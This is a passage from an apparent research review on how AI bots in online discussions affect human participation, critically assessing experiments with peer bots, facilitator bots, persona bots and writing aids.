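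However, the students said that questions and objections from AI peers had less emotional impact than those from humans. This is some evidence against one kind of slip, taking offence. It also fits earlier research reviewed by Oda and colleagues, in which people reacted less positively and less negatively to machines than to humans. The students thought the weaker impact could have been an advantage, but the AI peers objected too rarely for them to benefit much.

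The students found it easier to question the bots as well. They addressed 59 of their 74 questions, or 80%, to AI peers. Each student could question three AI peers and two other students, so an even spread would have been 60%. The students said they worried that questioning a human might seem confrontational, and one admitted to asking an AI about an opinion that a human had also expressed. But the 60% figure doesn't account for how many ideas each member put forward. If the AI peers put forward more than the humans did, there was more to ask them about.

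Students also said that having other humans there made them more respectful towards the AI. They thought that if they had been alone with the agents, they would have given orders and dismissed ideas that didn't interest them. Nobody took part in an AI-only session, so they were guessing about their own behaviour. If they are right, some of the courtesy that bots receive in groups depends on other humans being present, and may be meant for those humans.

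In an interview, one student described wondering, while looking for solutions, whether the AI peer concerned with care "would be satisfied" with the answer. This sounds like a slip, and the student may have been treating the agent as someone with feelings to consider. They could equally have been using its name as shorthand for the people it kept bringing up, as someone might ask what their old maths teacher would say about a proof. The second reading would be a point in the design's favour, because the agent was meant to remind students of a neglected viewpoint.

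The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many questions the students would have asked one another if all six members had been human. But the students thought more highly of the humans and still directed most of their questions to the bots, which shows that people can value one member's contributions more and find another easier to talk to.

### Wording that invites slips

If social cues set off social habits, a bot's wording should affect how often people slip. DeVrio and colleagues gathered 395 pieces of chatbot output from news reports, social media and research, all of which someone had described as humanlike or harmful. They sorted the wording into 19 types, such as expressions of emotion, vulnerability, intention, morality and relationships. They also suggest looking more broadly for signs of an inner life, a social position, a body or place in the physical world, independent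 decisions, and skill in conversation.

Many of these expressions have an obvious reply. Microsoft's Bing Chat once wrote "Please don't hate me", which invites reassurance. LaMDA thanked a user as "friend", which invites friendliness. Google's Bard described the scent of incense, and a user may respond by asking which kind it likes. These replies are inferred, since the taxonomy covers only what bots write.

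In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how 244 people responded to a chatbot they had been clearly told was an AI. The participants labelled 20 pictures with the chatbot, which got the first 12 right and the last 8 wrong. It then apologised and blamed poor cooling, dust and long working hours. The researchers varied its name and matching profile picture ("Jamie" or "AI-Bot-002"), whether it described its troubles with a lot of emotion or in a flat tone, and whether it used emojis.

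Two raters scored how much comfort people offered in their replies, on a scale from 1 to 9. The human identity, the emotional language and the emojis each increased it. With none of these features, the typical score was about 1.7, well inside the range for messages with no emotional support. With all three it was about 4.4, which is roughly the level of telling someone not to worry because everyone makes mistakes. (The paper reports logarithms, and these are the averages converted back to the original scale.)

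The empathy people reported didn't always match what they wrote. Emotional language and a human identity both increased reported empathy for the chatbot. Emojis led to more comforting messages but didn't significantly increase reported empathy, which would make sense if some slips are conversational habits and people answer a sad face as they usually would. Only emotional language made people significantly more willing to help the chatbot with its work, and the increase was modest, from 3.8 to 4.1 on a five-point scale.

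These results come from private conversations in which the chatbot talked about its own problems for four rounds, so people had little else to respond to. In a busy group discussion, a bot that complained about dust might get no reply, or one member might comfort it and set an example for the others. The experiment can't show which is more likely.

A bot can also invite reciprocity by adapting to the person it is talking to. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) argues that when a model mirrors a user's language, it imitates the give and take of a real conversation, and people feel closer to it and trust it more. DeVrio and colleagues include this kind of imitation among their 19 types. People may also respond to a bot's disclosures with their own, even though the bot has no life to disclose and can only imitate confiding in them. *REMINI* (Jiang, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work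 in which a chatbot that talked about itself in casual conversation got deeper and more personal stories in return.

Removing every such cue would be difficult, even from a bot that isn't given a persona with a personal past to talk about. Some humanlike wording is also useful. DeVrio and colleagues point out that words like "maybe" and "I don't know" remind readers that a bot can be wrong, but also make it seem aware of its own limits, as a person would be. Disclosure can also make a bot seem human. One reply in their collection, from Meta AI, begins "Haha, I'm just an AI", which tells readers that it is a program but also gives them a laugh to respond to.

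## How a bot can draw people into a discussion

Many people read online discussions but never post. According to research that Chakraborty and colleagues cite, common reasons are feeling unwelcome, not fitting in and getting too little response. People are also slow to post in new forums because there is nothing to reply to. A bot that joins as an ordinary member could help by answering a post that everyone else has passed over, asking a quiet member what they think, or writing the first message in an empty thread.

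A plain automatic reply could also help draw people into a discussion. The argument for a peer-like bot is that people may care who answers them. A reply that seems to come from another member invites a reply in return, and a bot that tells a story of its own may make others more comfortable telling theirs. This argument holds only if bots increase what humans contribute, and do so partly because they seem human.

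### The hybrid discussion experiment

Over four days in November 2026, Chakraborty and colleagues had 221 students on a marketing course discuss Thanksgiving memories and traditions for extra credit. The students were split across nine threads, each starting with three comments. Three threads had only humans, three included bots with no persona, and three included bots with personas that combined an age group, a gender and a writing style taken from real Reddit users. The platform assigned each new arrival to the thread with the fewest people, which kept the groups even but meant that assignment wasn't strictly random.

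Students had to post at least once and could finish after six minutes, though they could come back at any time during the four days. Each thread with AI had four bots, and after every two human comments the platform picked one bot at random and gave it a chance to post. Like the students, the bots had invented display names, and they had no AI label. The consent form told all students that AI agents might take part, but students did not know which members were bots.

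| | Humans only | Generic bots | Persona bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 74 | 74 |
| Posted but got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Comments per student | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Replies to bots, per student | – | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Similarity between human posts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| "Felt heard" (1–7) | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

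Far fewer students went unanswered in the threads with bots, mostly because the bots answered them. In the generic threads, students wrote only about 26 replies to one another, so at most about 26 of the 74 students heard from another student. At least 65% didn't, about the same share as in the human-only threads.

Replies made up about a third of students' comments in the threads with bots, compared with about a quarter in the human-only threads, and the extra replies went to the bots. The bots did not get students to write more. Comments per student and the share of students who posted again barely changed, and comments stayed at around 24 words. In the generic threads, students replied to one another about a quarter less often than in the human-only threads. This could be an early sign of bots crowding out replies between students, but with only three threads of each kind, it could easily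 be chance.

The students' posts also became more varied, as their average similarity in meaning fell from 0.40 to about 0.30. Students in human-only threads wrote mostly about common themes such as football and Friendsgiving (a Thanksgiving meal with friends), while those in threads with bots wrote more about games, films and other holidays.

The posts may have become more varied because replies are more specific than opening statements. One student wrote about a family dog that ate the Thanksgiving dinner, a generic bot asked whether there was enough left to salvage, and the student came back to continue the story. Without the question, the next post in that thread might have been another general account of turkey and relatives. If this explanation is right, any member who asked specific questions would have the same effect. The bots probably weren't setting an example of variety. When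 the researchers had GPT-5.2 continue 120 Reddit threads, generic bots' comments had an average similarity of 0.54 and persona bots' comments 0.46, compared with 0.23 for the human originals.

### Quick replies and second posts

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that bots sustain participation mainly by replying while people are still in the discussion. Students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, while those who got a later one had typically left. Nobody in the human-only threads got a reply within five minutes.

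The share of students who posted a second time is evidence against this plausible explanation. Only the threads with bots had quick replies, so if those replies had persuaded many students to post again, the share should have been clearly higher there. It was 55% and 58% with bots, against 56% without. Many of the students who got a quick reply would probably have posted again anyway.

The researchers controlled which threads had bots, but not who got a quick reply. A bot had its turn after two human comments, so replies came sooner in busy threads, and a student could trigger one by posting twice in a row. People who stay to chat are also more likely to see a reply and answer it. Because of the six-minute minimum, a student who posted soon after arriving still had time to fill when a quick reply came, whereas on a real forum they could have closed the page.

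The experiment's own data allow a fairer comparison. It was largely luck whether a student's first comment completed a pair, which triggered a bot's reply straight away. If quick replies keep people talking, students whose first comment completed a pair should have posted again more often than the others. A new experiment could also delay the bots' replies at random, by one minute for some people and an hour for others.

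### Questions and stories

Generic bots asked a question in 68% of their comments, compared with 54% for persona bots. Persona bots mostly talked about invented personal lives, using words like "I" and "my" in 94% of their comments, compared with 7% for generic bots.

Students replied to 31% of the generic bots' comments and 24% of the persona bots' comments. Per 100 posts, they wrote 23 replies to one another in the persona threads, 17 in the generic threads, and about 24 in the human-only threads. Chakraborty and colleagues see the persona threads' advantage over the generic threads as compensation for the persona bots' lower reply rate. Persona bots may have drawn less attention away from other students than generic bots did, but they didn't lead students to talk to one another more than they would have without bots.

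Personas showed no advantage on the questionnaire either. Students in the generic threads felt more heard than those in human-only threads, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Students in the persona threads felt no more heard than those without bots, even though they were the most likely to get a reply. Perhaps a question about someone's post shows interest in it, while an anecdote in reply can shift attention to the teller. However, the 0.6-point difference was the only clear one among several ratings, so it may not hold up in a larger study.

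### Writing aids

All four writing aids that Møller and colleagues tested made comments longer, but only the conversation starter made participation noticeably more balanced. People said they found the tools most helpful when they were "lost for words". Those with the chat window didn't simply paste in what the AI wrote, as only 13% to 16% of their comments overlapped directly with its text.

Groups with any of the four tools gave more "dislike" reactions than groups without AI. Groups with the conversation starter or the chat window also rated one another's comments as lower in quality. After adjustment for age, politics and other background, members' ratings of the replies to their own comments were clearly lower only in groups with the conversation starter, the tool that improved balance the most. The difference was about 0.3 points out of 5.

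Suspicion may explain part of this. Members thought around 40% of the others in their group were using AI, compared with 14% in groups without it. They may have rated good comments lower because they suspected AI, although many also described AI text as generic or robotic. When offered ready-made replies, people chose the agreeing one 49% of the time and the disagreeing one only 21%. A tool like this could produce many replies but few of the objections that would make a thread worth reading.

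### Facilitators

Facilitator bots can bring people in directly by asking quiet members to speak. Researchers often test them with a "hidden profile" task, in which each member receives only some of the facts about several options. The best option looks worse than it is until people pool what they know, so one silent member can keep the group from finding it.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew, some had a sixth participant as facilitator, and some had a facilitator bot that ran on GPT-4o and posted every 90 seconds. Groups with the bot brought up 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator.

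The bot seems to have worked mainly by getting silent members to contribute. Every member added at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the bot, compared with 39% of groups without help, 44% with the single message and 47% with a human facilitator. Groups with the bot shared more facts even though groups in every condition sent about the same number of messages.

The bot also singled people out more often than human facilitators did, addressing a particular member in 68% of its messages ("Red, we haven't heard from you") compared with 25% of theirs. Nearly a quarter of the human facilitators never did so, but they were ordinary participants, and trained ones might have been less shy. Some members appreciated the prompting, and one said "it reminded me to start sharing more". Others felt pressured or found it disruptive. The length of the bot's messages probably made this worse, since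 they averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the humans.

More sharing did not lead to better decisions. Groups with the bot chose the best city 23% of the time, compared with 31% for groups without help, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason is that the extra facts hardly changed which city looked best. If every group had added up the good and bad points its members mentioned, 63% of groups with the bot would have chosen correctly, compared with 60% of those without help. Groups also seemed to give more weight to facts about the city that everyone had favoured at the start.

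A later experiment, reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), had better results. It asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates. Each time someone posted, one model scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or argue for an alternative. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, a second model wrote the message. The bot was not told which candidate was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of groups without a bot and 56.5% of groups with one, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

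The bot may have succeeded here because it chose when to speak or because it challenged early agreement. The task may also have been easier. In the city task, everyone's facts pointed to the same wrong answer, but here each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so people had an obvious reason to compare what they knew.

The measure of success also favours a bot that helps people agree, because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Groups with a bot were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may come from the bot winning over a last dissenter when two people already had the right answer. Groups with the bot did not send more messages, and the words were spread just as unevenly among members. As in the city task, the bot changed what people talked about more than how much they talked.

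### Public and private prompts

If being singled out in front of others is uncomfortable, a private message might work better. Do, Kong and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, before today's models existed, with 42 groups who each wrote a slogan for a bake sale. Their bot messaged the person who had written least. A private message that named the person worked best for balancing participation, and people found it less intrusive and embarrassing than a public one. The bot also tried privately asking another member to bring the quiet person in, which people found less embarrassing than a direct prompt from the bot. Each of the six approaches was tested with only about seven groups, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

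In the hiring experiment, by contrast, people preferred the public bot. They rated it higher than the private one on seven of eight questions, and especially on whether it felt like a collaborator. Some people with the private bot disliked that it told each member something different.

The two results may be compatible, because the bots sent different kinds of private messages. In the slogan task, the bot only nudged the quiet member, and doing so privately spared them some embarrassment. In the hiring task, the private bot also sent summaries and counterarguments, and members couldn't know what the others had read. It may be best to nudge people privately and share everything else with the group, but neither experiment tested that combination.

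### Peers and facilitators side by side

*Towards Understanding The Impact of Generative AI Agent Roles* (Mukhopadhyay, Luther and colleagues, 2026) compared the two roles directly. Six teams of four, with members in the same room, solved digital escape-room puzzles once without AI, once with an AI peer called Ava and once with an AI facilitator called Fiona. Every three minutes, Ava offered ideas without knowing the solution, while Fiona summarised the discussion. Fiona also gave time reminders and suggested ways to divide the work.

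Teams largely ignored Fiona, whose summaries repeated what they had just said aloud. Ava had more influence, both good and bad. One participant said Ava's hints had led to most of their solutions, while others found its suggestions distracting or irrelevant. Some people admitted that they spoke less to their teammates because they were busy with Ava. One described Ava as a "fifth person that you interact with kind of alone".

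These preliminary findings come from interviews with 24 employees of one company, and they may not carry over to text chat. People talking in a room can easily ignore a panel on a screen, but in a chat, a facilitator's message appears in the same window as everyone else's. A summary is also more useful in a chat, where earlier messages scroll out of sight.

### Replies to insults

Insults can also drive people out of a discussion, so a bot that responds to insults might keep people in it. Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, tried this on Reddit between November 2019 and April 2020. When their software detected an insult from someone in the treatment group, it posted one of 35 replies written by the researchers. It might thank the person for their views but ask for civility, apologise for the tense situation,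 tell them to stop, or post a joke image. The accounts had ordinary usernames, and the researchers also posted from them by hand, so they looked like regular members.

Hemphill and colleagues had nearly 3,000 people in their treatment group. People who got an automated reply were as likely as the control group to post another insult in the following week. The control group posted an average of 1.14 insults that week, while the averages for the seven types of reply ranged from 1.17 to 1.28. These results are weaker than the paper's conclusion that automated replies can effectively reduce insults.

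In a model of how many insults people posted, a reply went with fewer insults only from people who had insulted others often. For someone with no earlier record of insults, a reply went with about 6% more. This increase shrank as the earlier rate rose, and became a decrease once insults made up more than about 5% of a person's earlier comments. For someone whose earlier comments had been 20% insults, the model predicts about 18% fewer insults after a reply. But replies did not reduce insults as a share of all comments, even for frequent insulters. Appreciative replies, which the researchers recommend, also went with fewer insults only from people who had posted many before.

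The trial had no neutral reply for comparison, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of getting any reply. It also followed only the people who posted insults. Their targets and other readers may have felt more welcome when someone objected, but the researchers didn't measure whether they stayed.

### What seeming human adds

A bot doesn't need a life story to make sure posts get answers. Generic bots did this nearly as well as persona bots, and students' posts were equally varied with either. But the generic bots also had human-sounding names and weren't labeled as bots, so the experiment can't show how students would have responded to an obvious bot account, such as one named ReplyBot. Adding that condition would be the simplest way to find out whether students were responding to a person they imagined or just to a good question.

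People may respond less to an obvious bot. In the Reddit awards experiment, people were more likely to write back to a sender who looked human, but neither kind of sender got them to post more. A humanlike account may therefore get more replies to its own messages without bringing people into the wider discussion.

Getting quiet members to speak seems to depend even less on a human appearance. Participants in the city task knew that their facilitator was an AI, but it got everyone to contribute more often than human facilitators did. This was probably because it called on people by name, which human facilitators were reluctant to do. Copying human manners more closely could have made it worse at drawing people in.

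No experiment here tested whether a bot's first message can start a discussion in an empty thread. Every thread in the Thanksgiving experiment started with three comments, and Møller and colleagues began their discussions with posts and comments from Reddit. Appearing human may matter most in an empty thread, because people can judge it only by who seems to be there. A covert bot would also mislead people most there, since they might join a community that has no other members.

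A forum that mainly wants fewer unanswered posts could start with a labelled bot that waits briefly for a human reply and, if none comes, asks a specific question about the post. The wait would let other members answer first, but too long a wait would miss people who are about to leave. The forum should judge the bot by whether people come back and reply to one another, rather than by the number of unanswered posts.

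## How a fluent or authoritative bot can make people hold back

The same complete, well-written reply that brings one person back to a discussion may convince another that there is nothing left to say. The argument that bots make people hold back runs as follows:

1. People post when they expect to add something and to be welcome.
2. A complete, polished message from a bot lowers that expectation.
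3. Therefore, people post less when such a bot is present.

The conclusion also requires that no other feature of the bot encourages participation more than its polish discourages it. If the conclusion holds, such bots crowd out human contributions.

A bot could crowd people out in at least four ways, each with different expected effects. It may take up the available time, because people can't write while they are reading its messages. This should matter most in a short live chat and very little in a thread that stays open for days. A bot may also make points that others were about to make. People should then drop those points but still make the ones it missed, in slow threads as well as live chats.

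People may hold back because they fear they can't write as well as the bot. If so, the least confident writers should go quiet first, and the effect should be weaker when everyone is anonymous. People may also take a bot's role as a sign that the matter is settled, as when a moderator's message reads like a ruling. In that case, changing the bot's label should change how much people write, even if its messages stay the same.

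Three of these mechanisms make people expect less from posting. Taking up time can reduce posting without changing that expectation, because someone with a good point may run out of time to make it. A fall in posting is therefore not enough to confirm the second premise.

### A shared board of ideas

In *When AI Joins the Brainstorm*, La Scala, Berney and colleagues (2025) studied 96 students designing digital products for a university course. Groups of up to five spent about 15 minutes typing short ideas onto a shared board. Some boards showed each idea immediately, and others showed the ideas only at the end of a round. Some groups also had an AI peer running on GPT-4o, and the board marked its ideas "AI-generated". The AI peer added one idea for every three from the students on the boards that updated immediately, and two per round on the others.

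On the live boards, students with the AI peer produced fewer ideas than students without it, by about 0.6 standard deviations. This estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 1.22. In rounds, the AI peer made no clear difference. La Scala and colleagues suggest that the AI peer's ideas interrupted students' thinking, an effect psychologists call production blocking.

This fits the time mechanism, because students working in rounds had uninterrupted time to think. It fits less well with the idea that the AI took the students' ideas before they could write them down. Students working in rounds saw the AI's ideas too, so they should also have had fewer left to contribute.

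However, each of the four conditions had its own classroom and human facilitator. Students with a live board and no AI produced far more ideas than those in the other three rooms, whose output was similar. One unusually lively room could therefore explain the whole difference. The analysis also treated students as independent, although members of a group saw the same ideas, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported range.

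The evidence on originality is even weaker. The AI's ideas were more original than the students', averaging 0.64 compared with 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. La Scala and colleagues report that students' ideas became slightly less original when the students worked in rounds with the AI. They suggest the cause is social loafing, in which people make less effort because a capable teammate is doing the work. But the estimated drop was similar on the live boards (0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.24 in rounds), and both estimates are consistent with no effect.

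The students posted anonymously, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a fear of looking worse than the AI. One student with an AI peer said the tool let them suggest ideas "without being afraid of saying something silly". Students with an AI peer also rated the tool as more useful and enjoyable than students without one did. Even if the AI reduced their output, it doesn't seem to have made them feel unwelcome.

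### Long messages in a short chat

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides better support for the time mechanism. In the study, 879 people divided real donations, worth $7,200 in total, among nine charities. In each of three rounds, groups of three talked for up to five minutes about three of the charities, and then each person privately chose a split. Groups that agreed more had more say over where the money went.

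In the first experiment, 204 people had a facilitator bot in every round, with a different model each time but the same simple instructions. In the second, 675 people had one round without a bot, one with a bot that mainly summarised, and one with a bot that looked for problems such as agreement without reasons and asked questions about them. The table gives averages per discussion.

| Facilitator | Words by the bot | Human messages | Words by humans |
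|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 226 | 12.4 | 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 539 | 10.3 | 116 |
| GPT-5 mini | 579 | 10.9 | 100 |
| *Second experiment* | | | |
| No bot | 0 | 15.0 | 134 |
| Summarising bot | 186 | 14.0 | 128 |
| Questioning bot | 120 | 14.0 | 132 |

People wrote fewer messages with the two wordier models than with Haiku. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, GPT-5 mini's messages would take nearly two and a half minutes to read, almost half the discussion time, while Haiku's would take just under one minute. The models differed in more than length, so a cleaner test would have one model give the same advice in short and long versions.

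Every group in the first experiment had a bot, so it can't show how much the wordy models reduced the number of human messages overall. In the second experiment, where the bots wrote much less, people in groups with a bot sent about 7% fewer messages than people in groups without one. The number of human words barely changed, and the small drop could easily be chance. A facilitator that keeps its messages short may therefore crowd out very little human discussion, even in five minutes.

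Parisi and colleagues also found no consistent change in how evenly people took part, which they measured as the variance in the number of messages per member. This measure falls automatically when everyone writes less. If every member of the Haiku groups had cut their messages by the same proportion until the total matched Gemini's, the variance would have dropped from 2.51 to about 1.73. The Gemini groups' variance was 1.75, so participation was probably no more even in those groups than in the Haiku groups.

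### Saying it first or saying it better

In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, the AI agent supplied most of the new ideas and people built on them. This fits the second mechanism if people had meant to make the same points themselves. But building on someone else's idea is also a contribution, so the agent may have changed how people contributed without reducing how much they contributed. Some pairs tried to slow the agent down with phrases like "hold your horses". Others were visibly frustrated but let it stay because, as one person put it, "sending her out didn't really feel worth it".

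The bot that Vuk and colleagues tested raised only arguments missing from the discussion, but it could still have made a point that someone was about to type. If this had happened often, groups with the bot should have raised fewer arguments of their own than groups without it. They raised more, though some of these may have repeated the bot's points.

There is less evidence on whether people fear falling short of a bot's standard. When Møller and colleagues tested writing aids, threads filled with AI-assisted text, yet people's comments got longer. But everyone in those groups had the same help, and 94% of the people with the chat window used it at least once. A more direct test would put people without such help into a thread full of polished text and check whether those who doubt their own writing post less.

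A different group may hold back on sites where people post partly to show what they know. Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* reports on Ching's research on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. According to Ching, the people most likely to withdraw are often knowledgeable contributors whose expertise is "no longer distinct from a chatbot's answer". They can meet a high standard, but they get less credit for it once everyone else appears to meet it too.

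### Whether authority silences people

Vuk and colleagues' experiments with their bot, ArgumentBot, are the best test of the role mechanism because the same program appeared under different labels. They ran the first experiment in July 2024 and the second, which added the AI labels, in December. The table shows the differences between people who had the bot and people who didn't, in standard deviations. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

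| Label | Arguments per person | Felt opportunity to take part | Felt representation of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | |
| Alex | +0.16* | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Alex (Moderator) | +0.33* | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| *Second experiment* | | | |
| Alex | −0.01 | −0.14* | −0.07 |
| Alex (Moderator) | +0.23* | −0.20* | −0.19* |
| Alex (AI Participant) | +0.06 | −0.12* | −0.15* |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | +0.15* | −0.16* | −0.19* |

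Calling the bot "Alex (Moderator)" instead of just "Alex" led people to raise more arguments, not fewer, in both experiments. In the first experiment, however, groups covered an average of 16.2 distinct arguments with either name, compared with 14.7 without a bot. The moderator label seems to have led more members to mention the same arguments without widening the group's range. This would make sense if people felt they should respond to a moderator. In the second experiment, groups with the moderator did cover more distinct arguments.

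The bot's wording may have mattered as much as its role. Every message it sent began with "Have you considered", which left the question open. A moderator that stated a conclusion might well have ended the discussion, but neither experiment tested this.

The researchers' measure of participation balance did not change under any label, but it would also stay the same if everyone in a group posted half as often, so this result is not evidence against crowding out. To detect crowding out, the researchers would need to compare the total number of human comments in groups with and without the bot.

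The drop in felt opportunity is also less certain than four significant results suggest. All four labels in the second experiment were compared with the same group, so if that group was unusually satisfied by chance, every version of the bot would look bad. For the two labels that appeared in both experiments, the average drop is only about 0.1 standard deviations.

Groups may also treat a facilitator's summaries as authoritative. In the charity study, the share of the money that groups gave to the Global Fund for Women was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising bot, and 5.5 points lower with the questioning bot, than with no bot. Yet the bots did not significantly increase agreement. Parisi and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that the bots often restated a split that one member had proposed, even an unusual one, which may have made it look like an official option. They didn't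 plan this analysis in advance, so the study is better evidence that a summary can steer a group than of how it does so.

Authority can also come from a bot's tone. In a bachelor's thesis, *The Hidden Influence of Robots*, Semerdzhiev (2026) had 20 pairs brainstorm with the robot Pepper for about 12 minutes on ways to improve campus life. Pepper assertively told half the pairs what they needed to think about, while for the others it praised their ideas and then extended them. The robot could speak uninvited, for instance after seven seconds of silence.

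Pairs with the supportive robot used more exploratory talk, in which people give reasons, question ideas and improve them together. The two robots made no difference to how evenly the partners spoke. One person with the assertive robot said it "took away from our creativity", while another credited it with an idea they wouldn't have had.

This is weak evidence that an assertive tone makes people hold back. The result for exploratory talk (*p* = 0.023) would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three kinds of talk. The assertive robot also spoke faster, so its wording may not have caused the difference. No pair worked without a robot, so the supportive robot may have encouraged exploratory talk, the assertive one may have suppressed it, or both.

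A gentle tone may not stop people from deferring to a bot either, if they think it knows a lot. One person with the supportive robot thought of it as "the expert in this field because he has all this information".

### Why felt and counted participation can differ

ArgumentBot posted three short messages in ten minutes, perhaps 50 words in all, and people in its second experiment felt they had less opportunity to take part. The bots in the charity study wrote at least twice as much in half the time, yet 196 of the 675 people in that study's second experiment gave inclusiveness as a reason for preferring one of them, and one person said the bot "made sure everyone was heard".

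These findings conflict less than they seem to. In Parisi and colleagues' survey, ratings of how fairly people took part did not improve with a bot. The comments about inclusiveness came from people explaining why they liked a bot best, and anyone who felt excluded would probably have preferred the round without one. Vuk and colleagues, by contrast, asked everyone the same question after a single discussion.

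The bots also did different things. The charity bots recapped what people had said, which can make someone feel heard even if they wrote only one message. ArgumentBot didn't check whether its arguments fitted the conversation. In one group, a member was worried about job losses when the bot raised the challenge of integrating AI into healthcare systems. The others carried on without answering it. A few interruptions like this could make a chat feel crowded even if they took up hardly any time.

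A message count also doesn't show whether people said what they wanted to say. Suppose someone plans to write about nurses' jobs but instead answers the moderator's question about rare symptoms. They have still posted one message, but may feel that they never got their turn. Similarly, people with each of Semerdzhiev's robots said they avoided personal or emotional subjects, but they could have spoken as many words as they would have alone.

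Payment can also keep the counts up, since people who feel unwelcome still have to post to get paid. The survey question may be another reason that feelings and counts differ. Vuk and colleagues asked whether all participants had an equal opportunity to contribute, so people had to judge other members' chances as well as their own. It would be more direct to ask people whether they had wanted to say anything but didn't, and why. Researchers could then distinguish people who ran out of time from people who saw that the bot had already made their point. They could also record, with consent, when people start a message and then delete it.

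### A forum where counsellors posted more

In *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities*, Zhang, Zheng and Yan (2026) describe a case in which people posted more after a fluent bot arrived. On a large Chinese platform, licensed counsellors answer patients' questions publicly for free and sell private consultations. In February 2023 the platform added an AI agent to Thoughts, one of its two main subforums. The agent replied to patients automatically and could keep a conversation going. It wrote nearly 100 times as many replies a week as the average counsellor, and its replies were about as long.

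Counsellors then posted more often in Thoughts, judging by comparisons with a similar platform, the same weeks a year earlier and the trend before the launch. The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The increase relative to the other platform was only marginally significant. Counsellors also rarely posted in Thoughts, averaging about one reply every three months over the whole period, so even a large percentage increase would mean few extra replies.

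The length of counsellors' replies did not change, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of stable effort. Length is a rough measure of effort, since a counsellor could use AI to write a reply of the same length in less time. Counsellors posted more after the agent arrived, even though each reply received fewer likes. Likes were already rare, at about one for every six replies across the study.

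Counsellors seem to have posted more mainly because they had more people to answer. Patients' posts in Thoughts roughly doubled relative to the previous year's pattern, probably because patients could now count on a quick reply. Once the researchers account for this growth, the increase in counsellors' posting disappears. The comparison with 2022 isn't ideal, because China still had strict Covid controls for most of that year, which could have affected demand for counselling.

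Some of the activity had also moved from Answers, the other main subforum, which had no AI agent. Patients' posts there fell by nearly two-thirds relative to the previous year's pattern, and counsellors replied less too. Someone looking only at Thoughts would have overestimated how much the agent increased participation.

How counsellors reacted may also have depended on why they posted. After the launch, those who had previously answered publicly but had no paying clients posted less, while those who had paying clients but had not answered publicly posted more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent discouraged people who valued recognition and gave those who wanted clients a reason to compete for attention.

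This is plausible, but the way counsellors were grouped could produce much of the same pattern without any AI. People who had never posted could not post less, and people chosen because they were active often become less active later. The group of unpaid helpers was also small, about 42 people.

Counsellors who posted after the launch also gained new clients, while those who didn't post lost some. Posting may have brought in clients, or counsellors with more time may have both posted more and taken on more clients. Most people on an ordinary forum have nothing to sell, so if the difference between counsellors and unpaid helpers is real, they are probably more like the unpaid helpers, and the forum's overall increase is a poor guide to what they would do.

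### Crowding out and leaving the site

A bot in a thread can crowd out human posters. People can also stop using a forum, even one without bots, because a chatbot answers their questions privately. Both reduce the number of human posts, but making a forum's bot quieter could bring back only the members it had crowded out, not those who now take their questions to ChatGPT.

Estimates of how many questions public sites lost after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 range from about a quarter to none. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* estimates that questions on Stack Overflow fell by 14% on average, and by 28% by May 2023. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, cite other studies that found a 25% fall in activity on Stack Overflow, an 8.3% fall in posts to Reddit advice communities and no fall in Reddit communities for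 developers. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical information with 90 hobby communities and found no decline, ruling out any fall larger than 3.4%. When they repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they often found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of communities were already growing or shrinking at different rates. This casts more doubt on the estimated decline for Reddit than on those for Stack Overflow, which their data don't cover and where a chatbot can often solve the problem outright.

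The questions people still ask in public may differ from those they asked before. On Stack Overflow, simpler and lower-quality questions were more likely to disappear, and the average quality of the rest rose. Shin and Son found a similar shift on South Korea's Naver Knowledge iN, where the most-viewed questions moved from basic facts towards troubleshooting, opinions and personal experience. A bot that answers everything would be least useful for these questions, because many of the people asking want to hear from someone who has been through the same thing.

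AI can also affect the people who answer questions. According to the University of Florida's *Using AI tools empowers and burdens users in online Q&A communities*, AI tools helped people on Stack Overflow write more answers and clearer ones. But people who relied heavily on the tools contributed less, because checking and reworking the output took effort. This differs from crowding out and from leaving for a chatbot, because people chose to use the AI that slows them down.

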